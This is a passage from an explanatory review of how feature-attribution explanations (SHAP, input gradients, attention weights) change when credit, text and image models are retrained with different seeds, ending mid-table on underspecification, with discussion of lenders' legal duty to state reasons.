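The paper also reports how feature rankings varied among networks with test accuracy above 78 percent. The latest repayment status was the most important feature in 34 percent of these networks and the least important in another 34 percent. The customer's sex was the most important in 9 percent according to one passage and about 12 percent according to another. If Kumar and colleagues ranked features by signed averages, "least important" may mean the most negative effect. The accuracy threshold was also very low. Of the 30,000 customers, 77.9 percent were good risks,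 so a network that approves everyone would almost reach it. Such a network could give everyone nearly the same score, in which case its attributions would be close to zero and their order mostly noise.

Logistic regression had similar accuracy, but its coefficients were stable whichever algorithm fitted it. This is expected because its training problem is convex, like that of the support vector machine in the digit experiments. A lender who can accept a logistic regression can therefore avoid giving reasons that depend on the seed.

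Kumar and colleagues also point out a moral hazard. A developer who knows that equally accurate networks have different explanations can train many of them and submit to a regulator the one whose explanations look best, for example one in which sex has little weight. Every attribution would be correctly calculated for the chosen network, so an auditor who saw only that network could not detect the selection.

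### Reasons that several models share

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a preprint on 24 tabular datasets, shows how much SHAP values depend on model type. When tree-based, linear and neural models made the same predictions, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5 in more than a third of 93,510 comparisons. Tree-based models trained on identical data had a correlation of 1.

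According to the preprint, the SHAP values of tree models with the same predictions become more similar as the data grow. This may not hold for neural networks, because SHAP values also depend on how a network responds to altered inputs that match no real applicant. Apicella and colleagues found low agreement between retrained networks on tabular data, generally lowest when the initial weights changed, but none of their datasets concerned credit.

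In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose reporting only what all good models agree on. As an illustration, they trained five networks on artificial data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, play interchangeable roles. The two features should have received equal credit for an input where they had the same value. One network, which had the second-lowest error of the five, ranked them in the opposite order from the other four. Averaging the networks still gave x₂ more credit than x₁ (4.65 against 3.90).

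Under their proposal, one feature ranks above another only if it does so in every model within a chosen error tolerance. Otherwise the two stay unranked. Their method works for linear models, kernel regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. A lender could still apply the same rule to a pool of retrained networks, although this would miss good networks outside the pool. For the woman who applied twice, all three facts counted against her in both networks. The first letter could have listed all three unranked, and she would have known that closing her credit lines might not be enough.

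### The duty to state reasons

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The official commentary adds that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said lenders may not use algorithms so complex that they cannot state such reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the regulation and does not depend on the circular. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if the decision has legal or similarly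 significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date of application. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so it is less clear that the postponement covers it. Neither Regulation B nor Article 86 requires reasons to stay the same after retraining, so a lender can accurately describe the network it used and still send the same applicant a different reason after the next update.

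## Language models fine-tuned more than once

Developers usually build a text classifier by adding a small output layer to a language model already trained on a large body of text, then fine-tuning the result. Two copies fine-tuned with different seeds start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the new layer's initial weights, the data order and the dropout masks. This shared start might make their attributions agree more closely than those of the image classifiers that Woerl and colleagues compared, which had no shared starting weights. Published measurements for fine-tuned language models range from close agreement to very little, partly because researchers turn attributions into word scores in different ways.

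### One score per word

Many of these experiments use BERT. It is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of a text to every other part. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, and twelve layers then update these lists. This pretrained part is called the encoder. The new output layer, or classification head, converts the encoder's result into a label.

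A token has 768 numbers and therefore 768 derivatives, which researchers have to reduce to one score. They can take the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives), or they can multiply each derivative by the token's matching number and add up the products. Suppose a token has only two numbers, (0.5, 0.5), and its gradient in one copy of the model is (3, −4). The length is 5 and the sum of products is −0.5. If the gradient in another copy is the opposite, (−3, 4), the length is still 5 but the sum is 0.5. The lengths match perfectly even though, judging by the sums, the word counts for the label in one copy and against it in the other.

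### Sixteen classifiers, each trained twice

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested four pretrained encoders: BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and a smaller version of each. They fine-tuned every encoder on four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews (IMDB) and short biographies labeled by profession. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained a second copy with different initial weights in the classification head. The two copies gave the same label to 88 to 98 percent of the test texts.

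Zafar and colleagues trained either none of the encoder's layers or only the last two, which limited how much the copies could differ, since at least ten of BERT's twelve layers were identical in both. For a task with two classes, the head has about 395,000 weights, compared with 110 million in BERT.

They compared the top 25 percent of tokens on texts to which both copies gave the same label. They measured Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either set. It is stricter than top-k overlap. If two maps share four of their top five words, the overlap is 80 percent but the Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 67 percent. For the top 25 percent of tokens, random scores would give a Jaccard similarity of about 14 percent. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations, and the similarity between a trained classifier and the same pretrained encoder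 with an untrained, random head.

| Method | Two trained copies | Range | Trained and untrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 68% | 47–81% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 45–81% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 35–82% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 50–75% | 29% |

An average of 68 percent means that two copies typically disagree about one of the top five words. The last column shows that the input gradients of a classifier that had learned the task and one with a random head were just as similar. The agreement must therefore come largely from the shared encoder, and it isn't evidence that the two trained copies learned to rely on the same words. Training did make the SHAP maps more alike.

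Zafar and colleagues used the length of the gradient as the score, which may explain why the random head made so little difference. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) instead added up positive and negative contributions in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. When they randomized the output layer's weights in a fine-tuned BERT classifier, the typical cosine between the old and new integrated gradients maps fell to about zero. A random head can easily reverse the sign of a word's contribution while leaving its size much the same. The high figures for gradients in the table may therefore hide differences in sign.

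The paper by Zafar and colleagues includes a sentence on which two copies diverged. It opens with "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn" and adds that the film's subtler touches serve as "coloring rather than substance". Both copies labeled this positive. By the input gradient, their top six tokens were:

| First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|
| substance, rather, at, yarn, coloring, movie | heart, -tly, suspense, at, yarn, def- |

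The second copy's list contains both halves of "deftly", which the program had split. The two lists share only "at" and "yarn". A person reading the first list might think the classifier had relied mostly on the end of the sentence, while someone reading the second might think it had relied mostly on the beginning. The lists have a Jaccard similarity of 20 percent, well below the average for SST2, which was between 53 and 73 percent depending on the encoder. In another example, about "an infectious cultural fable", the copies had the same five top words.

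Map similarity varied widely between encoders. On whole film reviews, the two RoBERTa copies gave the same label 97 percent of the time, but their integrated gradients maps had a similarity of only 36 percent. For the smaller version of BERT, the similarity was 82 percent. Since there was only one pair of copies per combination, some of this difference could be due to chance.

To test how well saliency scores identify the words a model depends on, Zafar and colleagues replaced words in order of their scores until the label changed. For BERT on whole film reviews, they had to replace 10 percent of the words when they followed the SHAP scores, 46 percent when they followed the input gradient, and 58 percent in random order. This test gives SHAP an advantage because it replaces words with the same "unknown word" token that SHAP used when computing its scores, so SHAP may not be the best guide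 to whether two copies depend on the same words.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, got the opposite result for BERT with a similar test. They masked more and more words and measured how quickly the classifier's performance fell. On a dataset of sentence pairs, performance fell no faster when they masked words in order of a sampled Shapley value than when they masked them at random, but it fell much faster when they used gradient lengths. It is therefore uncertain which row of the table best reflects what the copies have in common.

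Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the text may cause some of the disagreement, because a favourable review usually contains several words of praise, much as a photograph of a car shows both wheels and headlights.

### Two hundred copies of a French model

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) used far more copies and found much less agreement. The study first appeared in French in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model with 110 million weights, to distinguish opinion pieces from news reports. They did this 200 times, each with a different seed but the same 8,000 articles from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 percent.

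The researchers explained the labels with layer-wise relevance propagation and chose two news texts of about 50 tokens each. To compare the maps of one text, they randomly divided the copies into two groups, joined each group's maps into one list and computed the correlation between the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times. The result is roughly the correlation between the maps of two individual copies.

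For all 200 copies, the correlation was 0.15 on the first text and 0.39 on the second. Using only the 50 most accurate copies raised the correlations to 0.18 and 0.47, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. Weak copies were not the main cause of the divergence. The correlations for the two texts differ so much that neither is a good estimate for news articles in general.

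These values fall on either side of 0.26, the cosine between the input gradients of image classifiers trained from scratch. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it gives no sign that starting from the same pretrained weights made CamemBERT's maps agree better.

CamemBERT's copies may have been freer to diverge than those of Zafar and colleagues. Bogaert and colleagues describe fine-tuning as training a new head and don't say whether the pretrained layers also changed. But their learning rate of 0.00002 is typical for fine-tuning a whole network, and Atanasova and colleagues used the same rate for BERT on two of their three datasets. If all twelve layers changed, the copies could develop different intermediate patterns as well as different heads. The attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, could also be responsible for the divergence, because it can give different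 maps to networks that compute the same function. Repeating the comparison with integrated gradients, which doesn't have this problem, would show how much of the divergence remains.

Some of the differences would affect what a reader concludes. Bogaert and colleagues show maps from three copies of the classifier, all of which correctly labeled the same news passage about a political motion. The maps for seeds 1 and 2 mostly highlight punctuation, quotation marks, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. The map for seed 3 highlights nouns for the political actors, such as "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne". A journalist who saw only one of the first two maps might conclude that the classifier identifies news by its style, while the third map suggests that it relies on political subjects.

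For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the share of adjectives and the number of quotation marks. Its explanations were the same in every run, but it was only 88.9 percent accurate.

The researchers then used ten fine-tuned copies of CamemBERT to improve the logistic regression. They averaged each word's attribution over 1,000 articles and kept the words that ranked among the top 100 in at least five copies. From these lists they derived nine new features by hand, including the share of verbs such as "declared" that introduce a quotation. The new features raised the logistic regression's accuracy on articles from a different newspaper, *Le Soir*, from 76.8 to 80.6 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best CamemBERT copy. So the words that recurred across copies and articles held information that was useful beyond the original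 data, even though single maps varied greatly.

Bogaert and colleagues also suggest that scoring each word separately may be too simple for a model that combines many words. If a classifier reacts to a pattern, such as a source followed by a quotation, an attribution method has to divide the credit among the words in the pattern. Two copies of the classifier might then have different word scores even though they use the same pattern.

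### Stable averages and unstable maps

Atanasova and colleagues instead used different seeds to test the attribution methods. They trained five copies each of BERT and two older types of network, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets.

Their consistency test checks whether a method's maps differ more when the networks differ more. For each text, they measured the distance between two networks' internal activations and the distance between their maps, then computed the rank correlation between the two distances. A method scores well if the distances rise and fall together, even when the maps are far apart, so the score doesn't indicate how similar two networks' maps are.

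No method was best for every network. LIME and gradient methods did well for BERT, while occlusion did best for the LSTM. The researchers included untrained networks so that some pairs would have very different activations. This makes a high score harder to interpret, because a method might get one by distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones without reflecting subtler differences between seeds.

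The same study shows that the average quality of the maps can be stable across seeds. People had marked the words in each text that justified its label, and Atanasova and colleagues scored how highly a map ranked these words, with 1 as a perfect score. On the sentence pairs, BERT's gradient maps scored 0.615 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the five copies. On tweets, the best method scored 0.774, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

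Despite such small differences, the copies' maps can disagree widely about a single tweet, and a developer who checks only the average score would not notice. Annotators marked about ten of the 20 tokens in an average tweet, so one copy's map could highlight five of those ten and another's the other five, and both would score equally well.

### The dispute over attention weights

Some text classifiers produce word scores when they make a prediction. In the simplest case, an attention layer gives each token a positive weight, with all weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to average the tokens' representations. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that the weights don't explain a prediction, because substituting very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged.

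Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such a result needs a baseline, because finding other attention weights that work is less surprising if ordinary retraining already changes them a lot. They trained eight copies of an LSTM classifier with different seeds and measured how much the attention weights diverged, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights on entirely different tokens.

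The attention weights were "surprisingly robust" to a change of seed on sentences from film reviews. When the task was to detect diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, they were close to arbitrary for patients without the disease. This is plausible because the summary of a patient with diabetes usually contains a few telling words, while a summary of nearly 2,000 tokens that never mentions the disease has no obvious words for the attention layer to weight heavily.

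Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. On the film sentences, one such network reached a divergence of 0.51, and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.823 compared with 0.831 for the original. Networks for this task can therefore have very different attention and nearly equal accuracy, but the eight ordinary training runs didn't produce any that did.

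*SEAT* (2022) later described ordinary attention as unstable across seeds on the same film sentences, because the divergences had a long tail of high values. The earlier, more reassuring result can also be correct if most sentences have similar weights in every copy and a minority have very different ones. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter about the diabetes data, where it found especially large differences for both LSTMs and convolutional networks.

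These results don't transfer directly to BERT or CamemBERT, which have many sets of attention weights in every layer and so no single weight per word.

### Repeating the pretraining

The fine-tuning experiments did not vary pretraining, which may be a larger source of variation. Every copy of CamemBERT had the same encoder, produced by a single pretraining run with one set of initial weights and one order of texts. A second pretraining run would produce a different encoder, and the similarity that Zafar and colleagues found between trained and untrained heads would then probably fall, because it depended on their shared encoder.

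Pretraining takes far longer than fine-tuning. Bogaert and colleagues list 13 days for CamemBERT's pretraining and four minutes for each pass through the fine-tuning data. At two passes per copy, fine-tuning 200 copies takes about 27 hours, while pretraining CamemBERT 200 times in a row would take about seven years. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, and repeating their pretraining is too expensive for outside researchers, so the evidence has to come from small models.

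Two public collections make such research possible. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides reproductions of BERT so that researchers can check whether a finding holds for more than one pretraining run. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, which does the same for Pythia, a family of text-generating models. It includes nine runs of a version with only 14 million weights, each saved at 154 points during training.

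*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses these nine runs to study attention heads, the components that compute each set of attention weights. It looks for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. In single runs of two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million weights, such heads emerged along similar trajectories during training. The study then repeats the procedure on the nine small runs to compare when the heads appear and where they are in the network. The heads can differ even if the word attributions agree. For example, two copies might have the relevant head in different layers and still rely on the same neighbouring word to interpret "bank".

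To measure how much pretraining contributes to differences in word attributions, a researcher could fine-tune each of several MultiBERTs encoders several times on the same task. If models fine-tuned from the same encoder had much more similar maps than models fine-tuned from different encoders, most of the variation would come from pretraining, and experiments that repeat only the fine-tuning would understate the variation. Researchers can repeat the fine-tuning of a large model with public weights, but they usually have only one pretraining run to start from.

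## Which random choices and design choices change the maps most

A new seed usually changes the initial weights, the data order and the dropout masks together, so comparing seeds doesn't show which affects the maps most. In a September 2026 preprint, Apicella and colleagues changed them one at a time.

### One source of chance at a time

Apicella and colleagues trained 8,000 networks on five datasets. The three tabular datasets contain 617 acoustic measurements of spoken letters (ISOLET), 64 pixel values of handwritten digits, and 21 values from artificial waveforms. The other two are collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). The researchers trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on the tables and ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on the images. For each dataset and each of four mini-batch sizes, they trained four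 pools of 100 networks. The networks in one pool differed only in initial weights, in another only in data order, in a third only in dropout masks, and in the fourth in all three.

They kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, and raised that tolerance in steps from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For each pair of these networks, they measured the top-k overlap between the attributions for inputs that both networks labeled the same.

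On the tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, and higher when only the data order or the dropout masks varied. Varying everything gave much the same overlap as varying only the initial weights. This pattern broadly held for input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, and for values of k from 5 to 25 percent of the features. On the images, the gap between the sources of randomness was smaller. The error bars in the plots show the spread across pairs and inputs rather than the uncertainty of the average, so small gaps are hard to judge.

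The number of networks with near-best accuracy didn't predict how much their attributions diverged. On ISOLET, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points when the initial weights varied and about 1 point when only the data order did. Varying the initial weights therefore left fewer networks within a given tolerance of the best, but those networks disagreed more in both their labels and their attributions. On the image datasets, raising the tolerance admitted more networks but hardly changed the overlap between their attributions. This is weak evidence for Fashion-MNIST, because almost all the networks qualified at a small tolerance, and raising it meant comparing nearly the same networks again. CIFAR-10 is a better test because the number of qualifying networks grew more gradually.

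### The smaller gap on pictures

Accidental agreement, one of several reasons Apicella and colleagues suggest for the smaller gap, doesn't explain it, because random maps have the same expected overlap, k/d, for pictures and tables. ISOLET also isn't a very small table, since its top 10 percent contains 62 columns. They also suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar early features from any starting point. The experiment can't confirm this because, as they acknowledge, the type of data and the architecture changed together.

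The learning rate also differed, at 0.001 for the tabular networks and 0.1 for the picture networks. Both used the same weight decay (0.0001) and the same momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. Over a whole training run, weight decay would shrink a weight that receives no other updates by less than 2 percent in the tabular networks and, if the learning rate stayed constant, by more than 80 percent in the picture networks.

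Weights that receive no updates except weight decay, such as those attached to the black corner pixels of MNIST, can affect an input gradient without affecting any prediction on real data. When 100 tabular networks start from the same weights, they all keep nearly the same remnants of those weights, which makes their maps more alike than if each had started from different weights. Some of the high overlap after a change of data order could therefore come from this shared noise rather than from features that the networks all learned to use. Repeating the tabular experiment with stronger weight decay would test this explanation. Using more than one fixed set of starting weights would also help, because every network in the data-order and dropout pools began with the weights from seed 0.

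### Fixing the initial weights of image classifiers

Woerl and colleagues also tested the effect of starting every copy of ResNet18 from the same weights, using input gradients. The signal-to-noise ratio was 0.694 when the initial weights varied and 0.830 when they were the same, which correspond to cosines of about 0.33 and 0.41. Even with the same initial weights, the copies' maps highlighted different places. The improvement is also uncertain, because in the paper's main comparison ResNet18 with varying initial weights has a ratio of only 0.589 on Imagenette and 0.555 on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't explain why the baseline is higher in this test, and the difference is almost as large as the effect of fixing the weights.

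Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, also tested the effect of data order. They trained 100 networks from one set of initial weights and 100 from another, using the same 100 data orders for both. The table shows the average cosine similarity between two networks' input gradients for the same picture.

| Initial weights | Data order | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 0.0753 |
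| Different | Same | 0.0758 |
| Same (first set) | Different | 0.0879 |
| Same (second set) | Different | 0.0855 |

Sharing a data order had no effect on how similar two networks' saliency maps were, and sharing initial weights made the maps only slightly more similar. Two networks that shared both would be identical on a deterministic computer, and their maps would have a cosine similarity of 1. Changing either one is therefore enough to produce nearly all the divergence, so it makes little sense to divide the divergence between the two.

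All four cosines are much lower than those of Woerl and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained their networks to a very low error on the training set without randomly altering the pictures, which may have made the gradients noisier. Wang and colleagues expect that with longer training, the initial weights matter less and the data order matters more. If so, the shorter, slower training of the tabular networks could help explain why their initial weights mattered more.

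### Width, depth and nonlinearity

Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each design, to find out which design choices matter. The networks had one to four convolutional layers and between 4 and 128 filters, each of which detects one pattern. Some designs included ReLU or max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, and others had neither.

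More filters made the maps more alike. The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as it would if each network averaged over many partly independent computations. Adding layers lowered the ratio. The most prominent change was a sharp drop after adding ReLU or max pooling. Replacing batch normalization, a common way of rescaling the values between layers, with another kind of normalization hardly mattered (0.694 against 0.702 for ResNet18).

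The simplest networks without ReLU or max pooling had by far the most stable gradients. Woerl and colleagues describe training these networks as a convex problem, so the seed has little effect on the result. Deeper linear networks, whose training isn't convex, had noisier gradients even though they still computed linear functions. But a linear network has the same input gradient for every photograph, so its map for "shirt" can't show which part of a particular shirt mattered.

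Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect of width on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They also found that a narrow network's map resembles a wide network's map more than it resembles another narrow network's. This makes sense because, within one type of architecture, the average map of 100 networks was almost the same at every width, and individual wide networks' maps were closer to that average. If the maps of two narrow networks have a cosine of 0.04 and those of two wide networks 0.16, the maps of a narrow and a wide network should have a cosine of about √(0.04 × 0.16) = 0.08. Greater width didn't always increase agreement. On the two harder datasets, agreement was relatively high for some very narrow networks, fell as width increased, then rose again. Wang and colleagues link the dip to networks that are only just large enough to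 memorise their training pictures.

They also tested vision transformers, which Woerl and colleagues had left for future work. Maps from transformers generally varied much more between seeds than maps from convolutional networks, though wider transformers varied less. These were small transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and transformers usually need far more images than it contains, so large pretrained ones may vary less.

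### More data, smoothing and training penalties

More training data can make attributions more stable. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP explanations from similarly good models on five public datasets. The explanations varied greatly with fewer than 128 examples and became more alike as the sample grew. They were often more alike for ensembles whose members each learn from a random resample of the data.

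The 128-example threshold is not general. The German Credit networks had 700 training examples, and their top five columns still overlapped by only 27 percent between seeds. The number of examples needed for consistent maps depends on the network's size and on what the examples leave undetermined. For example, if two columns are always equal, adding rows won't determine how to divide importance between them.

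Training each network on half a million photographs doesn't guarantee similar maps. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two copies of ResNet50 on separate halves of ImageNet and compared their maps before and after smoothing. They smoothed each map by averaging the maps for 100 noisy versions of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does. The last two columns show the Jaccard similarity between the two networks' sets of 500 highest-scored pixels, which would be about 0.5 percent for random maps.

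| Method | Structural similarity | Smoothed | Shared top pixels | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 11.0% | 15.8% |

The two Grad-CAM maps are nearly the same by structural similarity but share few of their highest-scored pixels. Each cell of ResNet50's 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid covers about 1,000 pixels of the photograph, so two maps with peaks in neighbouring cells can highlight the same general area and still have few top pixels in common.

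To see the effect of smoothing in one dimension, suppose one network's score has the slope 1 + 3 cos(20x) and another's has the slope 1 − 3 cos(20x). At x = 0 the slopes are 4 and −2, so the gradients have opposite signs. Averaging each slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 almost cancels the cosine terms and gives about 1.03 and 0.97. The maps now agree closely, but neither gives its own network's slope at x = 0. Ye and Farnia call this loss a lack of fidelity, and they suggest that someone debugging a particular misclassification should smooth less than someone looking for general patterns in the data.

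They also prove an upper limit on how much a smoothed map changes when one training example changes, and this limit falls to zero as the noise grows. Part of the gain may be trivial, because heavy smoothing can shrink the gradients toward zero, which makes any two maps more alike. The shared top pixels are better evidence of a real gain, since they don't depend on the maps' overall scale. Woerl and colleagues found little or no benefit from smoothing integrated gradients. The two results are compatible because smoothing removes rapid fluctuations, but if one network relies on a car's wheels and another on its headlights, their smoothed maps will still differ.

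Engineers can also encourage stable attributions during training. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) describes a general method of computing attributions while the network trains and adding a penalty to the error when they have an unwanted pattern. For the two identical columns, the penalty could be the squared difference between their attributions. Every run would then approach an even split, including in the two-layer version where weight decay made no difference. However, the data give no reason to prefer an even split, so the maps would agree because of the engineer's preference.

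Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje applied a penalty of this kind to genomics in *Fourier-Transform-Based Attribution Priors* (2020), to make attributions more stable and easier to interpret. A Fourier transform separates gradual from rapid variation, so the penalty can discourage attributions that change sharply from one DNA letter to the next. This is reasonable if meaningful DNA patterns are several letters long, but it may not suit other data.

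### Reproducible but still arbitrary

Training runs can differ even when every seed is fixed, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The software may also use different algorithms for the same operation from one run to the next. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used program for training networks. Fixed seeds and deterministic settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but exact repeats are generally not guaranteed on a different kind of processor or with another version of the software.

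Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (*Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2022) tried to make both the training and the explanations of two image classifiers deterministic, and published the code of the deterministic models. Such work is useful for audits because if a lender can rebuild the network behind a loan refusal, an auditor can check that the attributions in the refusal letter match the network's.

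A repeatable map can still be arbitrary. In the two-column example, one run favours x₁ and the other favours x₂ only because they start from different weights. The data support both results equally well, and rerunning with the same seed reproduces each one. An engineer who always uses seed 0 will therefore see stable maps and may wrongly conclude that the data determine them.

An engineer has to vary the seeds to learn how much a map depends on chance. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting an average attribution with its standard deviation across networks, or with the share of networks in which each feature is among the top k. If income is in the top three for 95 of 100 networks and debt for 40, debt's importance depends much more on the training run than income's does.

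### A new training run or a new kind of model

Explanations vary more between training runs for some kinds of model than for others. Spieker and colleagues compared their driving models, using 100 gradient-boosted tree models and the 32 graph neural networks that met their accuracy standard. For each traffic scene, they ranked the features by SHAP value and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models produce the same ranking. The average was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. This means the average rank correlation between pairs of models was about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks, so the networks' rankings were almost unrelated. The two kinds of model also received the scenes in different forms, which may account for part of the gap.

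When Spieker and colleagues counted only correct predictions, W rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The increase for the networks may not reflect greater agreement, because W averages 1/m for random rankings by m models and so tends to rise when fewer networks are correct and therefore counted.

Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features, which is no evidence of agreement, although the researchers found it reassuring. Kappa should be zero for chance agreement, but they assumed that a network is as likely to rate a feature important as unimportant. Calculated this way, kappa would be about 0.91 if every network picked one of 45 features at random, and about 0.60 if every network picked five.

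Thackshanaramana compared different kinds of model and concluded that the kind of model, or hypothesis class, is the main reason models with the same predictions have different attributions. Part of the evidence is that the SHAP values of tree models trained on the same data were perfectly correlated. Spieker and colleagues didn't compare trees with networks directly.

That perfect correlation comes from the experiment's design. The preprint says the experiment eliminates training variance, and Caraker and colleagues found that boosted trees without random sampling give the same result for every seed. The experiment therefore can't show whether retraining matters less than changing the model class. The preprint also acknowledges that some of the variation among neural networks falls outside its theorem.

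The theorem does identify a difference that retraining can't remove. Suppose the true score is x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃ + 2x₁x₂, where the three features are independent and average zero. A flexible model can learn this formula, but the best linear model is x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃, which leaves out the product. For the input (1, 1, 1), the scores are 5.5 and 3.5, so both models give the same positive label. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1.5 in the flexible model and 1, 1 and 1.5 in the linear one. The third feature is the least important in the first model and the most important in the second, and averaging over a hundred seeds would not change that. But the linear model is less accurate because it misses the product. The preprint requires the two models to give the same labels, not to fit the data equally well, so some of the disagreement it reports may come from models that a careful developer would reject.

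A fairer comparison varies both the seed and the kind of model, and measures both effects the same way. Brunet and colleagues did this with the Taiwanese card data and found that contradictory reasons were several times as common among good models of different types and settings as among retrained copies of one network. For image classifiers, Ye and Farnia compared unsmoothed input gradients. The top pixels of two ResNet50 copies trained with different recipes had a Jaccard similarity of 5.0 percent. The similarity was 5.3 percent between ResNet50 and the shallower ResNet34, so changing the depth made no more difference than changing the recipe. It was 2.5 percent between ResNet50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer.

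## Whether retrained networks have learned to use different evidence

When two retrained networks have different saliency maps, they may rely on different evidence, or the maps may exaggerate a tiny difference between them. Let w and h measure how clearly a car's wheels and headlights show in a photograph. Suppose one network's score for "car" is max(1.01w, h) and the other's is max(w, 1.01h). If w = h = 1, both scores are 1.01, but a gradient map highlights only the wheels for the first network and only the headlights for the second. Covering the wheels lowers the first score only to 1 and leaves the second at 1.01, so either network would still recognise the car from its headlights.

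Occlusion would show that the two networks are almost the same. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives a general bound showing that if two models differ little, the maps made by removing features also differ little. Gradient maps have no such guarantee, so finding out whether retrained networks use different evidence takes experiments that don't depend on the maps.

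### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared how retrained networks behave. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally low error on new data from the same source as the training data. An engineer can't tell these models apart by their ordinary test scores, so which one the engineer gets depends on chance. This can do harm because the models may behave differently where people use them.

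One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the infection rate β and the average duration of the illness D. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case numbers determine only this difference. A rate of 0.3 per day with an illness of 10 days fits them as well as a rate of 0.7 with an illness of 2 days, since both give 0.2. But 30 percent of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5 percent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D, much as the weights in the two-column table depended on their starting values.

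Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favor the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Since the marks helped to predict the label, every retrained copy of such a classifier should learn to use them and fail in the same way without them. If copies fail in different ways, the training data did not determine how each one would fail.

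To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues retrained each network several times, in most cases changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the copies had nearly equal ordinary test scores. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs changed or selected to expose a particular weakness. They checked whether the stress-test results varied much more between copies than the ordinary scores did, whether the ordinary scores predicted those results, and whether the differences were too systematic to be noise.

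### Damaged photographs and an unfamiliar camera

The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation for two image classifiers. BiT is a larger network pretrained on another photograph collection, and its copies differ only in fine-tuning. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
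| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
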